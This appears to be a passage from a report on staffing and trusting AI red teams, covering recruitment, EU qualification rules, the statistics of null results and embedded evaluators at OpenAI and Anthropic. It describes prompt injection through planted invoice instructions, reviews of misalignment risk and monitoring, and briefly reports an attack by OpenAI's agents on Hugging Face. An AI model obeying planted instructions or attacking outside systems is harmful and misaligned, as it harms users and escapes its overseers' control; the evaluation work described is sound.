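The team also needs someone to check whether its AI systems share blind spots. In *PersonaTeaming*, GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged the answers and was one of the targets. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against other OpenAI models. Padmakumar and colleagues generally got better attackers when the target also served as the judge during training. Using the same or related models in several roles is convenient and can work well for flaws the models can detect, such as obeying a planted instruction.

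AI systems are riskier as red team members when the flaw comes from something the model being tested doesn't know. Suppose a chatbot recommends water for a baby because it has not learned that this is dangerous. An attacker built from the same model is unlikely to ask about it, and a judge built from the same model may approve the answer. Running the attacker and judge another million times would mostly repeat the omission, just as the covariance result predicts for a second human team with the same background as the first. The team would miss the flaws that it most needed outside knowledge to find, and its report would show many tests and no sign of the problem.

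Using models from different developers may reduce the overlap, but the models could still share gaps if they learned from similar data. A paediatrician who chooses some of the questions and reads a random sample of the answers the judge passed has a better chance of finding the error.

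## Choosing and qualifying the members

A paediatrician can catch a chatbot's dangerous advice about babies only if the red team includes one. Developers have mostly found red team members by inviting specialists, paying crowd workers or holding contests, and each method tends to bring in some kinds of people and miss others.

### How developers have recruited

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Some exercises used handpicked specialists, some used crowds, and some used language models to generate the attacks. Crowd members had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and could reach the model only through a programming interface. Specialists had fewer limits on their time and sometimes received versions of the model without safeguards. In two cases, red-teaming continued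 for six or seven months before release.

The crowds focused on harms that were quick to provoke, so harder ones may have gone untested. Specialists explored their subjects in more detail, but the organisers had chosen those subjects. Because the specialists also had more time and better access, the six cases cannot show how much their expertise mattered. Feffer and colleagues point out that nobody had tried giving a crowd open-ended instructions and generous resources. Such a crowd would have less reason to focus on harms that were easy to provoke, though it would still need experts to judge what it found.

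OpenAI decides whom to invite based on the subjects it wants to test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that for GPT-4 the company prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misleading images and bias was more relevant. The company also considers education, age, gender, location and languages. It may invite individuals, academic groups or specialist firms.

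Invitation works well for finding people with a public record of expertise, but it is likely to miss people whose knowledge leaves no such record, such as a bank clerk who has spent years listening to fraud victims. Two chemists with similar CVs may also differ greatly in their ability to find flaws. Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers with their own research or business interests gain an advantage from seeing a model early.

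Contests let people prove their ability without a CV. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by making AI models break their rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the opening competition offered $300,000 for hijacking AI agents with planted instructions. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. The best performer on the original Arena, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a company looking for security experts would probably never have invited.

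A contest selects for skills that its organisers can score. They can easily check whether an agent has followed a planted instruction, but they would need a doctor to score entries about unsafe medical advice. Contests also favour people who have spare time and enjoy competing, so they may miss specialists such as hospital virologists.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The Arena still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson thinks that number would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them engaged. The new site offers challenges for beginners, training certificates and a way for top performers to join real testing projects. Fredrikson believes an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could become fairly competent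 without years of experience. This may be optimistic, since Gray Swan benefits from a large community, but the lawyer's success gives it some support.

The public Arena offers only models with safeguards. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes with unprotected models, and it vets the participants in these contests and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. A company could use the public contest to find talented people, then vet them to decide whom to trust with more access.

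### What the EU's code of practice requires

The EU has written down in some detail what a qualified team looks like. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. An appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers the people who evaluate these models. Each team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk it is testing for. The appendix lists three indicative qualifications:

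- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for that risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The team as a whole must have both kinds of knowledge, but no single member needs both. A fraud investigator without a degree could qualify to help test for large-scale manipulation if a colleague supplied the technical expertise. But the four risks that every signatory must consider are manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Unless a company identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, the appendix gives it little reason to recruit someone who knows about caste prejudice.

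Signatories must also give the team adequate resources, including, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, relevant training data and past test results. The team needs enough computing power and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. According to the appendix, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations, whereas the clinicians in Balazadeh's workshop had about two hours.

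The team must match the elicitation skills of likely misusers and test the model in the set-up customers are expected to use. Two virologists with PhDs would not meet this standard if they tested a model without the search tools its users will have.

Companies must normally also use independent outside evaluators, who need significant expertise in the risk, technical skill, experience of evaluating models and proper information security. The company may not store or analyse their prompts and results without permission. It may go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be acceptable, or if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint anyone qualified. If the search fails, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

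These standards apply to the full assessment a company carries out before releasing a model. Samwald and colleagues exempt the lighter tests companies run during development.

### Who is bound, and how enforcement stands

The code is voluntary, although the AI Act itself is binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show in some other way that it meets its duties. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The duties behind the appendix fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The chapter covers models, not the products built on them,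 so it normally doesn't apply to a firm that only builds an app on another company's model.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Office can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

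The EU also struggles to find qualified people. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. The code's lead drafters had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They recommended copying the UK's AI Security Institute, which used its own head-hunters, unusually high pay and fast hiring to recruit from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those recruits know advanced models well, but they may share some blind spots because they come from the same three companies.

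Publicly known enforcement so far consists mainly of requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up such requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories note that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

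A company can easily state that its team is qualified. METR (2025), a non-profit evaluator, has published a template safety framework that companies can adapt, with sections on qualified teams and adequate resources. To learn whether a company has changed whom it hires, the AI Office would have to ask who did the work.

Regulators are still working out what to require of external evaluators. The AI Office held a workshop on their qualifications and independence (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). It has also asked experts for advice on evaluators who would be embedded in companies (European Commission, *Call for participants*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers.

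### American and Japanese guidance

Official guidance in the United States and Japan recommends a similar mix of skills without listing degrees or years of experience. NIST's voluntary *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) recommends teams that are varied in demographics and discipline, with expertise in the subject and awareness of the culture in which people will use the system. It also allows members of the public to serve as red teamers and suggests that experts could check or improve their prompts. Under this guidance, a Basque speaker with no technical background would clearly qualify for a team.

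NIST's AI 800-1 (second public draft, January 2025) deals with deliberate misuse and asks developers to start by describing who might misuse a model. The skills a team needs would therefore depend on the attacker it has to imitate. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) pairs people who can plan and carry out attacks with experts in the field where the system will be used.

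### The dispute over credentials

Microsoft objected to the EU's list while the code was still a draft. Its comments, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, went to the German economics ministry in April 2025, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). Microsoft wanted the drafters to remove what it called "overly detailed credentials" for internal teams, to recognize the value of diverse expertise.

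Microsoft argued that asking for a PhD favours one type of assessor, even though no standard exists for measuring whether an assessor is ready and no evidence shows that such credentials help. It added that in a large company, researchers may design an evaluation that security engineers then run, so it may be unclear whose qualifications count. Microsoft also wanted outside evaluation to be optional, because few people are qualified to do it.

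Microsoft would benefit from lighter rules, but it makes a good point about evidence. In Nielsen's usability study, the most successful evaluators owed much of their lead to experience with telephone systems. That supports asking for relevant work experience more than asking for a PhD.

The case for minimum qualifications is that an unqualified team can give false assurance by failing to elicit all that a model can do. Meta's 2024 hacking tests show how misleading that can be.

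However, the Meta example also shows that credentials guarantee little. Meta's researchers had designed a published benchmark, so they would probably have satisfied the EU's list, while the lawyer who topped Gray Swan's rankings might not have. None of the listed qualifications measures skill at finding flaws. A PhD shows that someone can do research, a published method shows that others took their test seriously, and three years' work shows that they have had time to learn about a field.

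The final code partly addresses Microsoft's objection, since it calls the qualifications indicative and accepts equivalent experience. A minimum standard makes most sense for a risk such as biological weapons, where an unqualified tester might not recognise a bad test or a dangerous answer. It makes less sense for prejudice, because some of the people who know most about it have never done research or worked in the field.

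A more direct way to assess candidates would be to give them an older model with known flaws and see what they find. The organisers of the railway-signalling experiment planted faults for a similar purpose. Whoever runs the test should count false alarms as well as successes, and check how much the candidates' findings overlap. The method would still favour people who are good at finding familiar kinds of flaw, since it can only score them on flaws that are already known.

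### Assembling a team

Suppose a small company sells an assistant that reads email, sorts job applications and pays invoices for businesses in Germany, India and Brazil. It built the product on another developer's model, so the EU code's safety chapter does not apply to it. The company first lists the ways the assistant might cause harm, then considers whom to hire.

| Possible harm | Who should test it | Access | Judge |
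|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal hides instructions in an invoice, and the assistant pays the wrong account | A security engineer who has attacked AI agents | A full copy of the product with dummy bank accounts | A program that checks where the money went |
| A gang uses the assistant to hold hundreds of fraudulent conversations | A former bank fraud investigator | Ordinary customer accounts with monitoring switched on | The investigator, who compares the results with the gang's existing tools |
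| The assistant misreads an honest request and pays the wrong amount | Bookkeepers who work in German, Hindi and Portuguese | The product as customers see it | A second bookkeeper who works in the same language |
| The assistant favours some job applicants because of their surnames or addresses | People in each country who know recruitment and local prejudices | A programming interface that can run many near-identical applications | A statistical comparison, and a reader from the affected group |

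The bookkeepers are on the team to catch details that an engineer in another country could easily overlook. In Germany, "1.500 euros" means fifteen hundred euros, and an assistant that reads the full stop as a decimal point would pay one euro fifty. In India, people write 150,000 as "1,50,000".

The company should let the testers change the list before it finalizes the plan. Managers in Berlin might not think of surnames as a source of bias, just as the American categories in the Singapore challenge left out caste until the Indian experts added it. The company also needs an AI engineer to lead the work, repeat prompts and run automated attacks.

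None of the organizers of the exercises Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 published a complete cost, so a small company has little to copy. The figures below are invented, but the full plan takes somewhat fewer than the 143 person-days Ofcom estimated for its imaginary chatbot.

| Members | Full plan (person-days) | Small budget (person-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AI engineer | 20 | 12 |
| Security engineer | 20 | 10 |
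| Fraud investigator | 8 | 3 |
| Three bookkeepers as testers | 30 | 15 |
| Three bookkeepers as second judges | 12 | 0 |
| Three specialists in recruitment and prejudice | 15 | 5 (India only) |
| Total | 105 | 45 |

With the small budget, the company halves the security engineer's time because automated attackers are good at planting instructions and a program can check the results. It can also save time wherever a reliable test already exists. Ahmad and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide whether a subject needs human testers.

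Dropping the second judges does little harm to checks on whether the assistant paid the right amount, because the AI engineer can compare the payment with the invoice once a bookkeeper has explained the local conventions. It does more harm when the team has to decide whether a message to a customer was misleading, since there may then be only one person on the team who can read it.

In three days, the fraud investigator can describe a likely gang and read some results. An experiment with volunteers would take longer, so the company will not learn how many more victims a gang could handle with the assistant's help.

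The small budget also leaves no money to test for prejudice in Germany or Brazil. The company could turn off the sorting of job applications in those countries until it can afford a test. It would lose some sales, but this would protect applicants better than a quick check by an engineer who doesn't know the local prejudices.

A person with two relevant skills, such as a Hindi-speaking bookkeeper who had also worked in recruitment, could cover part of two jobs, as Nielsen's double specialists did. But such people are hard to find, and hiring one would leave the team with only one person's view of both subjects.

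Even the full plan covers only one of India's many languages. Microsoft argued in its comments on the EU code that developers should have to test only in the languages they claim to support. Under that approach, this company would have to find a Tamil-speaking bookkeeper or stop advertising the assistant to customers who write in Tamil.

Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers record why they included or excluded people, what blind spots the team may have, and which significant risks they knowingly left untested. With the small budget, the company's list of untested risks would include prejudice in Germany and Brazil, problems in every Indian language except Hindi, and how useful the assistant could be to a fraud gang.

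## How a team's credibility affects what its findings are worth

A customer who reads that a red team found no serious flaw in an email assistant has to decide how much to trust the team. Calling a team credible can mean that it is likely to be right or that people are likely to believe it, and either can easily be true without the other.

Meta's researchers underestimated language models' hacking ability in 2024, but they were easy to believe because they worked for a leading developer. Although the lawyer who topped Gray Swan's rankings was exceptionally good at breaking models, a company could easily have ignored an unsolicited email from a lawyer who said its AI agent was unsafe.

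A team can also lose trust for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Such ties might influence which risks an evaluator studies or how serious it says they are, but they don't affect whether a prompt produces a dangerous answer when somebody else tries it.

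Some people have trusted METR, the non-profit evaluator, as an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

### Why null results depend most on trust

Credibility matters most when a team reports finding nothing, because the reader has no flaw to examine. How much a null result should reassure the reader depends on two numbers:

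chance of a flaw after a null result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance the reader gave, before the test, that a serious flaw exists, and d is the chance that the team would find it if it exists. The formula assumes that the team never reports a flaw that isn't there.

Suppose two teams test the same 100 models, 50 of which have a serious flaw, and both write the same sentence in their reports when they find nothing. The first team has a 90% chance of finding each flaw, so it misses five and finds nothing in 55 models (those five and the 50 sound ones). A model in which this team finds nothing has a 5 in 55 chance of being flawed, or about 9%. The second team has a 30% chance of finding each flaw, so it misses 35 and finds nothing in 85 models, which makes the chance 35 in 85, or about 41%.

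| Chance of a flaw before the test | After a null result from a 30% team | From a 60% team | From a 90% team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 47% |

Two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same null result if they started with different beliefs about the model. Someone who was almost sure that a model was dangerous should still think there is a roughly even chance that it is, even after an excellent team has found nothing.

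Readers rarely know d, the probability that a team will find a flaw if there is one. A reader who thinks a team's d is equally likely to be 90% or 30% should treat it as 60%. If that reader initially put the chance of a flaw at 50%, a test that finds nothing lowers it to 29%. Evidence that the team's d is 90% could lower it to 9% without another test.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a particular flaw, and each of two red teams has a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. If the teams have unrelated blind spots and neither finds it, the chance that the flaw exists falls to 33%. If the second team has exactly the same blind spots as the first, its search adds no information, and the chance stays at the 41% left by the first team's search.

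Qualifications like those in the EU's code are a rough guide to d. A trial with planted flaws gives a more direct estimate, but a small trial leaves a lot of doubt. A team that found nine out of ten planted flaws might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. If a system had a 50% chance of containing a flaw before testing, and this team found none, the remaining chance would be somewhere between less than 1% and 31%. The planted flaws might also be easier to find than real ones.

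The report also has to specify who tested what. The small company with the email assistant would mislead its German customers if it announced that its red team had found no bias against job applicants, because its small budget paid for that test only in India. The team's d for bias in Germany was zero, so its null result gives those customers no evidence about whether the assistant is biased there.

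### Checking a positive finding

A team that finds a flaw can share the prompt, the model's version and settings, and the number of tries. A sceptic can then repeat the attack, so even an unknown tester can prove that a flaw exists.

Repeating a test shows whether the model gives the answer, but not whether the answer is harmful. Two teams could get identical replies and still disagree about the harm, as the psychiatrists did about answers on suicide. If a report includes the replies, readers can at least see what the teams disagree about.

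A team's credibility matters more when outsiders can't repeat its tests. A team that defeats a model's safeguards against biological weapons would be reckless to publish its prompts, and outsiders have no access to a model that its developer uses only internally. In either case, a government institute or another evaluator could repeat the test in private and publish whether the attack worked. Readers would then be relying on the honesty of two organisations instead of one.

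Covert chatbot tests by journalists raise most of these problems at once. In an invented example, a newspaper headline reports that testers posing as ordinary customers got three of five chatbots to propose terrorist attacks. Working undercover helps because the companies can't prepare for the test and the testers face the same safeguards as any customer. But the headline leaves out most of what readers need to know.

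The result depends heavily on the number of tries. Suppose five equally safe chatbots each refuse such requests 98% of the time, and the testers try each one 50 times. Each chatbot then has a 64% chance of failing at least once, so on average about three of the five will fail. Readers of the headline may think that three chatbots usually help terrorists and two never do.

Readers also need to know who judged the replies. A reporter probably can't tell whether a horrifying plan would help an attacker, but a former counter-terrorism officer might. The testers' employer also matters, because a company that sells chatbot filters would benefit from an alarming result.

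If the newspaper published the conversations with the dangerous details removed, or let an independent expert read them in full, readers would have good reason to believe that the chatbots gave those replies. They would still know little about how often this happens or whether the plans would work. A second tester could learn more by using the same prompts from new accounts on a different day. But the companies might have changed their models by then, so failing to repeat the result would not show that the newspaper was wrong.

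### Independence and money

An evaluator that relies on a developer for income has a reason not to displease it. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It also says the companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or offer them any reward that depends on what they find.

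The letter doesn't rule out a fixed fee, which removes the incentive to reach a particular conclusion in one report. But an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the company. The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluators with different expertise, who would be free to explain where they disagree. A company would then find it harder to pick one lenient evaluator and rely on its verdict.

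METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that much money from other sources, METR can risk offending a developer. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate on the next.

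The interpretability company Goodfire, one of four organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI, is harder to classify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a reader may still wonder how a possible future offer affects it. These ties make a favourable public report from Goodfire less convincing than one from an organisation that OpenAI had never tried to buy, though they don't make Goodfire less likely to find flaws.

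Independence can also reduce a team's knowledge. People who have never worked for a developer may not know where its records are or which of its tests the staff distrust. Those who have recently left may still have friends there, own shares in the company or hold a grudge against it. Disclosing these interests helps readers judge them, whereas excluding everyone who has them might leave few qualified evaluators.

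### Access and the right to publish

The terms of an assessment can vary a lot, even for one evaluator. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The three METR researchers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it.

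Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training and safeguards were good. They thought the risk report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. This is in effect a null result with an openly acknowledged low d.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled team that saw only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

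Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions, and that during its review they changed some wording, clarifications and points of method but none of their conclusions. The published review criticises Anthropic, so readers have good reason to believe that the company did not use its power to suppress criticism this time. A favourable review under the same terms would deserve more suspicion, because outsiders could not know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

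A small change to the formula shows the cost of such a power. If a company hides a share h of the findings its evaluators make, and readers can't tell a hidden finding from no finding, the public should replace d with:

effective detection rate = d × (1 − h)

If a red team catches 90% of flaws but its client hides half of its findings, outsiders learn of only 45%. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a product has a particular flaw. If no finding is published, the chance that the flaw exists is still 35%, compared with 9% if the client publishes everything. The company still learns everything the team found, so a secret red team can improve a product while doing little to reassure anyone outside.

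Evaluators can recover much of this loss if they are allowed to disclose that the company removed something important. METR was allowed to do this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive further data. It could redact non-public information from the review, but METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

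In October, Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish all the relevant evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

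Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

OpenAI's arrangements began a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the four have published detailed terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

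| Assessment | Access | Company's power over publication | What the evaluator may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its written reasoning, including a "railfree" version | OpenAI had to approve the post | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact | That Anthropic did neither |
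| METR on automated research, November | Private risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Whether redactions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affected the conclusions |
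| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and nothing about internal-only models may appear | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but will be allowed to publish results only about released models. As far as the public is concerned, h is 1 for the internal model, so the absence of bad news about it will be no evidence at all. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so its members will be able to draw conclusions that the public can't.

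Apollo Research faces a different restriction. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but it also lets the company block a true statement that no document supports. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

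Companies also want time to fix flaws before evaluators publish them. OpenAI included this in the principles for outside assessors that it published in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), and the terms announced in November let it request delays. Security researchers have long accepted such delays because early publication can help attackers. That argument is much weaker for a finding that nobody could exploit, such as a badly designed safety test. Evaluators have good reason to insist on a deadline, because an open-ended delay would let a company release its next model before customers learned what was wrong with the last one.

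### Closer access against dependence

In September 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Addressing one concern can worsen the other, because evaluators who work inside a company can study it more closely but need its permission to be there.

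NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after details emerged of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the actual scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

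Von Arx values interviews because employees tell evaluators what they are missing, which raises d. An employee who knows the company will hear about a conversation may say less, so the approval rule could lower d even if OpenAI never refuses a request.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, said publicly that the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak knew the subject well, having been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, but a fired employee may also have a grievance. OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

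The formula for hidden findings gives a rough way to compare the value of better access with the value of freedom to publish. Suppose, as an invented example, that an outside team with complete freedom to publish would find a serious flaw 30% of the time, and that the same team working inside the company would find it 90% of the time. The public learns more from the inside team unless the company hides more than two-thirds of such findings. This advantage disappears if access adds little, but when access is much better, it may be worth accepting some company control over publication.

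The calculation doesn't account for evaluators holding back. A team that wants to return next year may avoid a harsh conclusion without being asked to, and no redaction notice would show it. METR's two reviews of Anthropic are mildly reassuring because both included unwelcome conclusions while METR had or wanted closer access, but they cover only one evaluator and one company over a few weeks.

Access also requires the company to trust the evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Every additional person with access to a developer's secrets adds some risk of a leak, which is a legitimate reason to screen evaluators, but screening could also keep out critics. Transluce has agreed to let OpenAI approve its embedded staff, with checks for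 security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the debate about verification starts from the wrong premise. She says that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or refute. If so, even an honest evaluator with full access can offer only a judgement, and readers need to see the evidence behind it. Anthropic objects that some evidence is dangerous or commercially sensitive. That is a reasonable objection to publishing details such as computing resources or methods of attack, but a less convincing reason to withhold how many hours a team worked, what its members knew, which tests they skipped or how often their methods failed.

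### When an organisation ignores its red team

A red team can be right, independent and free to publish, and still change nothing. The US Department of Defense has had this problem for decades in red teaming that involved human opponents and conventional computers. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) used "red team" for devil's advocates and independent advisers as well as people who play the enemy. In the board's view, all of them challenge an organisation's norms, which makes red teaming largely a matter of the organisation's culture.

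The Defense Science Board attributed failures to red teams themselves as well as to the people who receive their reports. The first common cause on its list was a red team that does not take its assignment seriously. The Board also recommended red teams as a protection against bias, conflicts of interest and inexperience. Inexperience is common in the Defense Department because leaders change posts so often. New leaders probably have the most to learn from a red team, but they have had little time to find out whether it is any good.

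Nine years later, the DoD Inspector General's *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* found that cyber red teams did not report vulnerabilities effectively to the organisations they had tested, and that those organisations did not fix every vulnerability. Officials had also failed to include reviews of the team members' proficiency and training. A commander who received a report therefore had little official evidence of whether the team was competent.

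*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is the closest study of these problems in AI. The researchers interviewed 17 people in China involved in or close to red teaming generative AI, whom they recruited through social networks and then through participants' suggestions. Of the 15 people whose employers the paper gives, six worked in technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects. The participants' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

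Ren and colleagues found that organisations marginalised vulnerable red teamers and that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after a product's release. They attribute these problems partly to resistance and inertia within organisations. They also cite earlier research in which companies treated work on AI ethics as a low-status chore and often gave it to women or members of other under-represented groups. If the same happens in red teaming, organisations may discount reports of subtle harms from the people most likely to be right about them.

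Interviews can reveal such patterns but not how common they are. Staff in a mostly new, young sample may have seen little of what happens to a finding after it reaches senior managers, and people who feel ignored may be more eager to be interviewed. Counts of how many findings each company fixed, split by whether junior or senior testers reported them, would be better evidence. Companies have little reason to allow such a count because publishing red-team results can damage their reputations, as Ren and colleagues note.

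The researchers recommend studying users' needs and involving red teamers throughout development. Starting earlier would give a company time to act on a finding before announcing a launch date. But a 26-year-old in their first year on the job would still need support from someone with the authority to delay the product.
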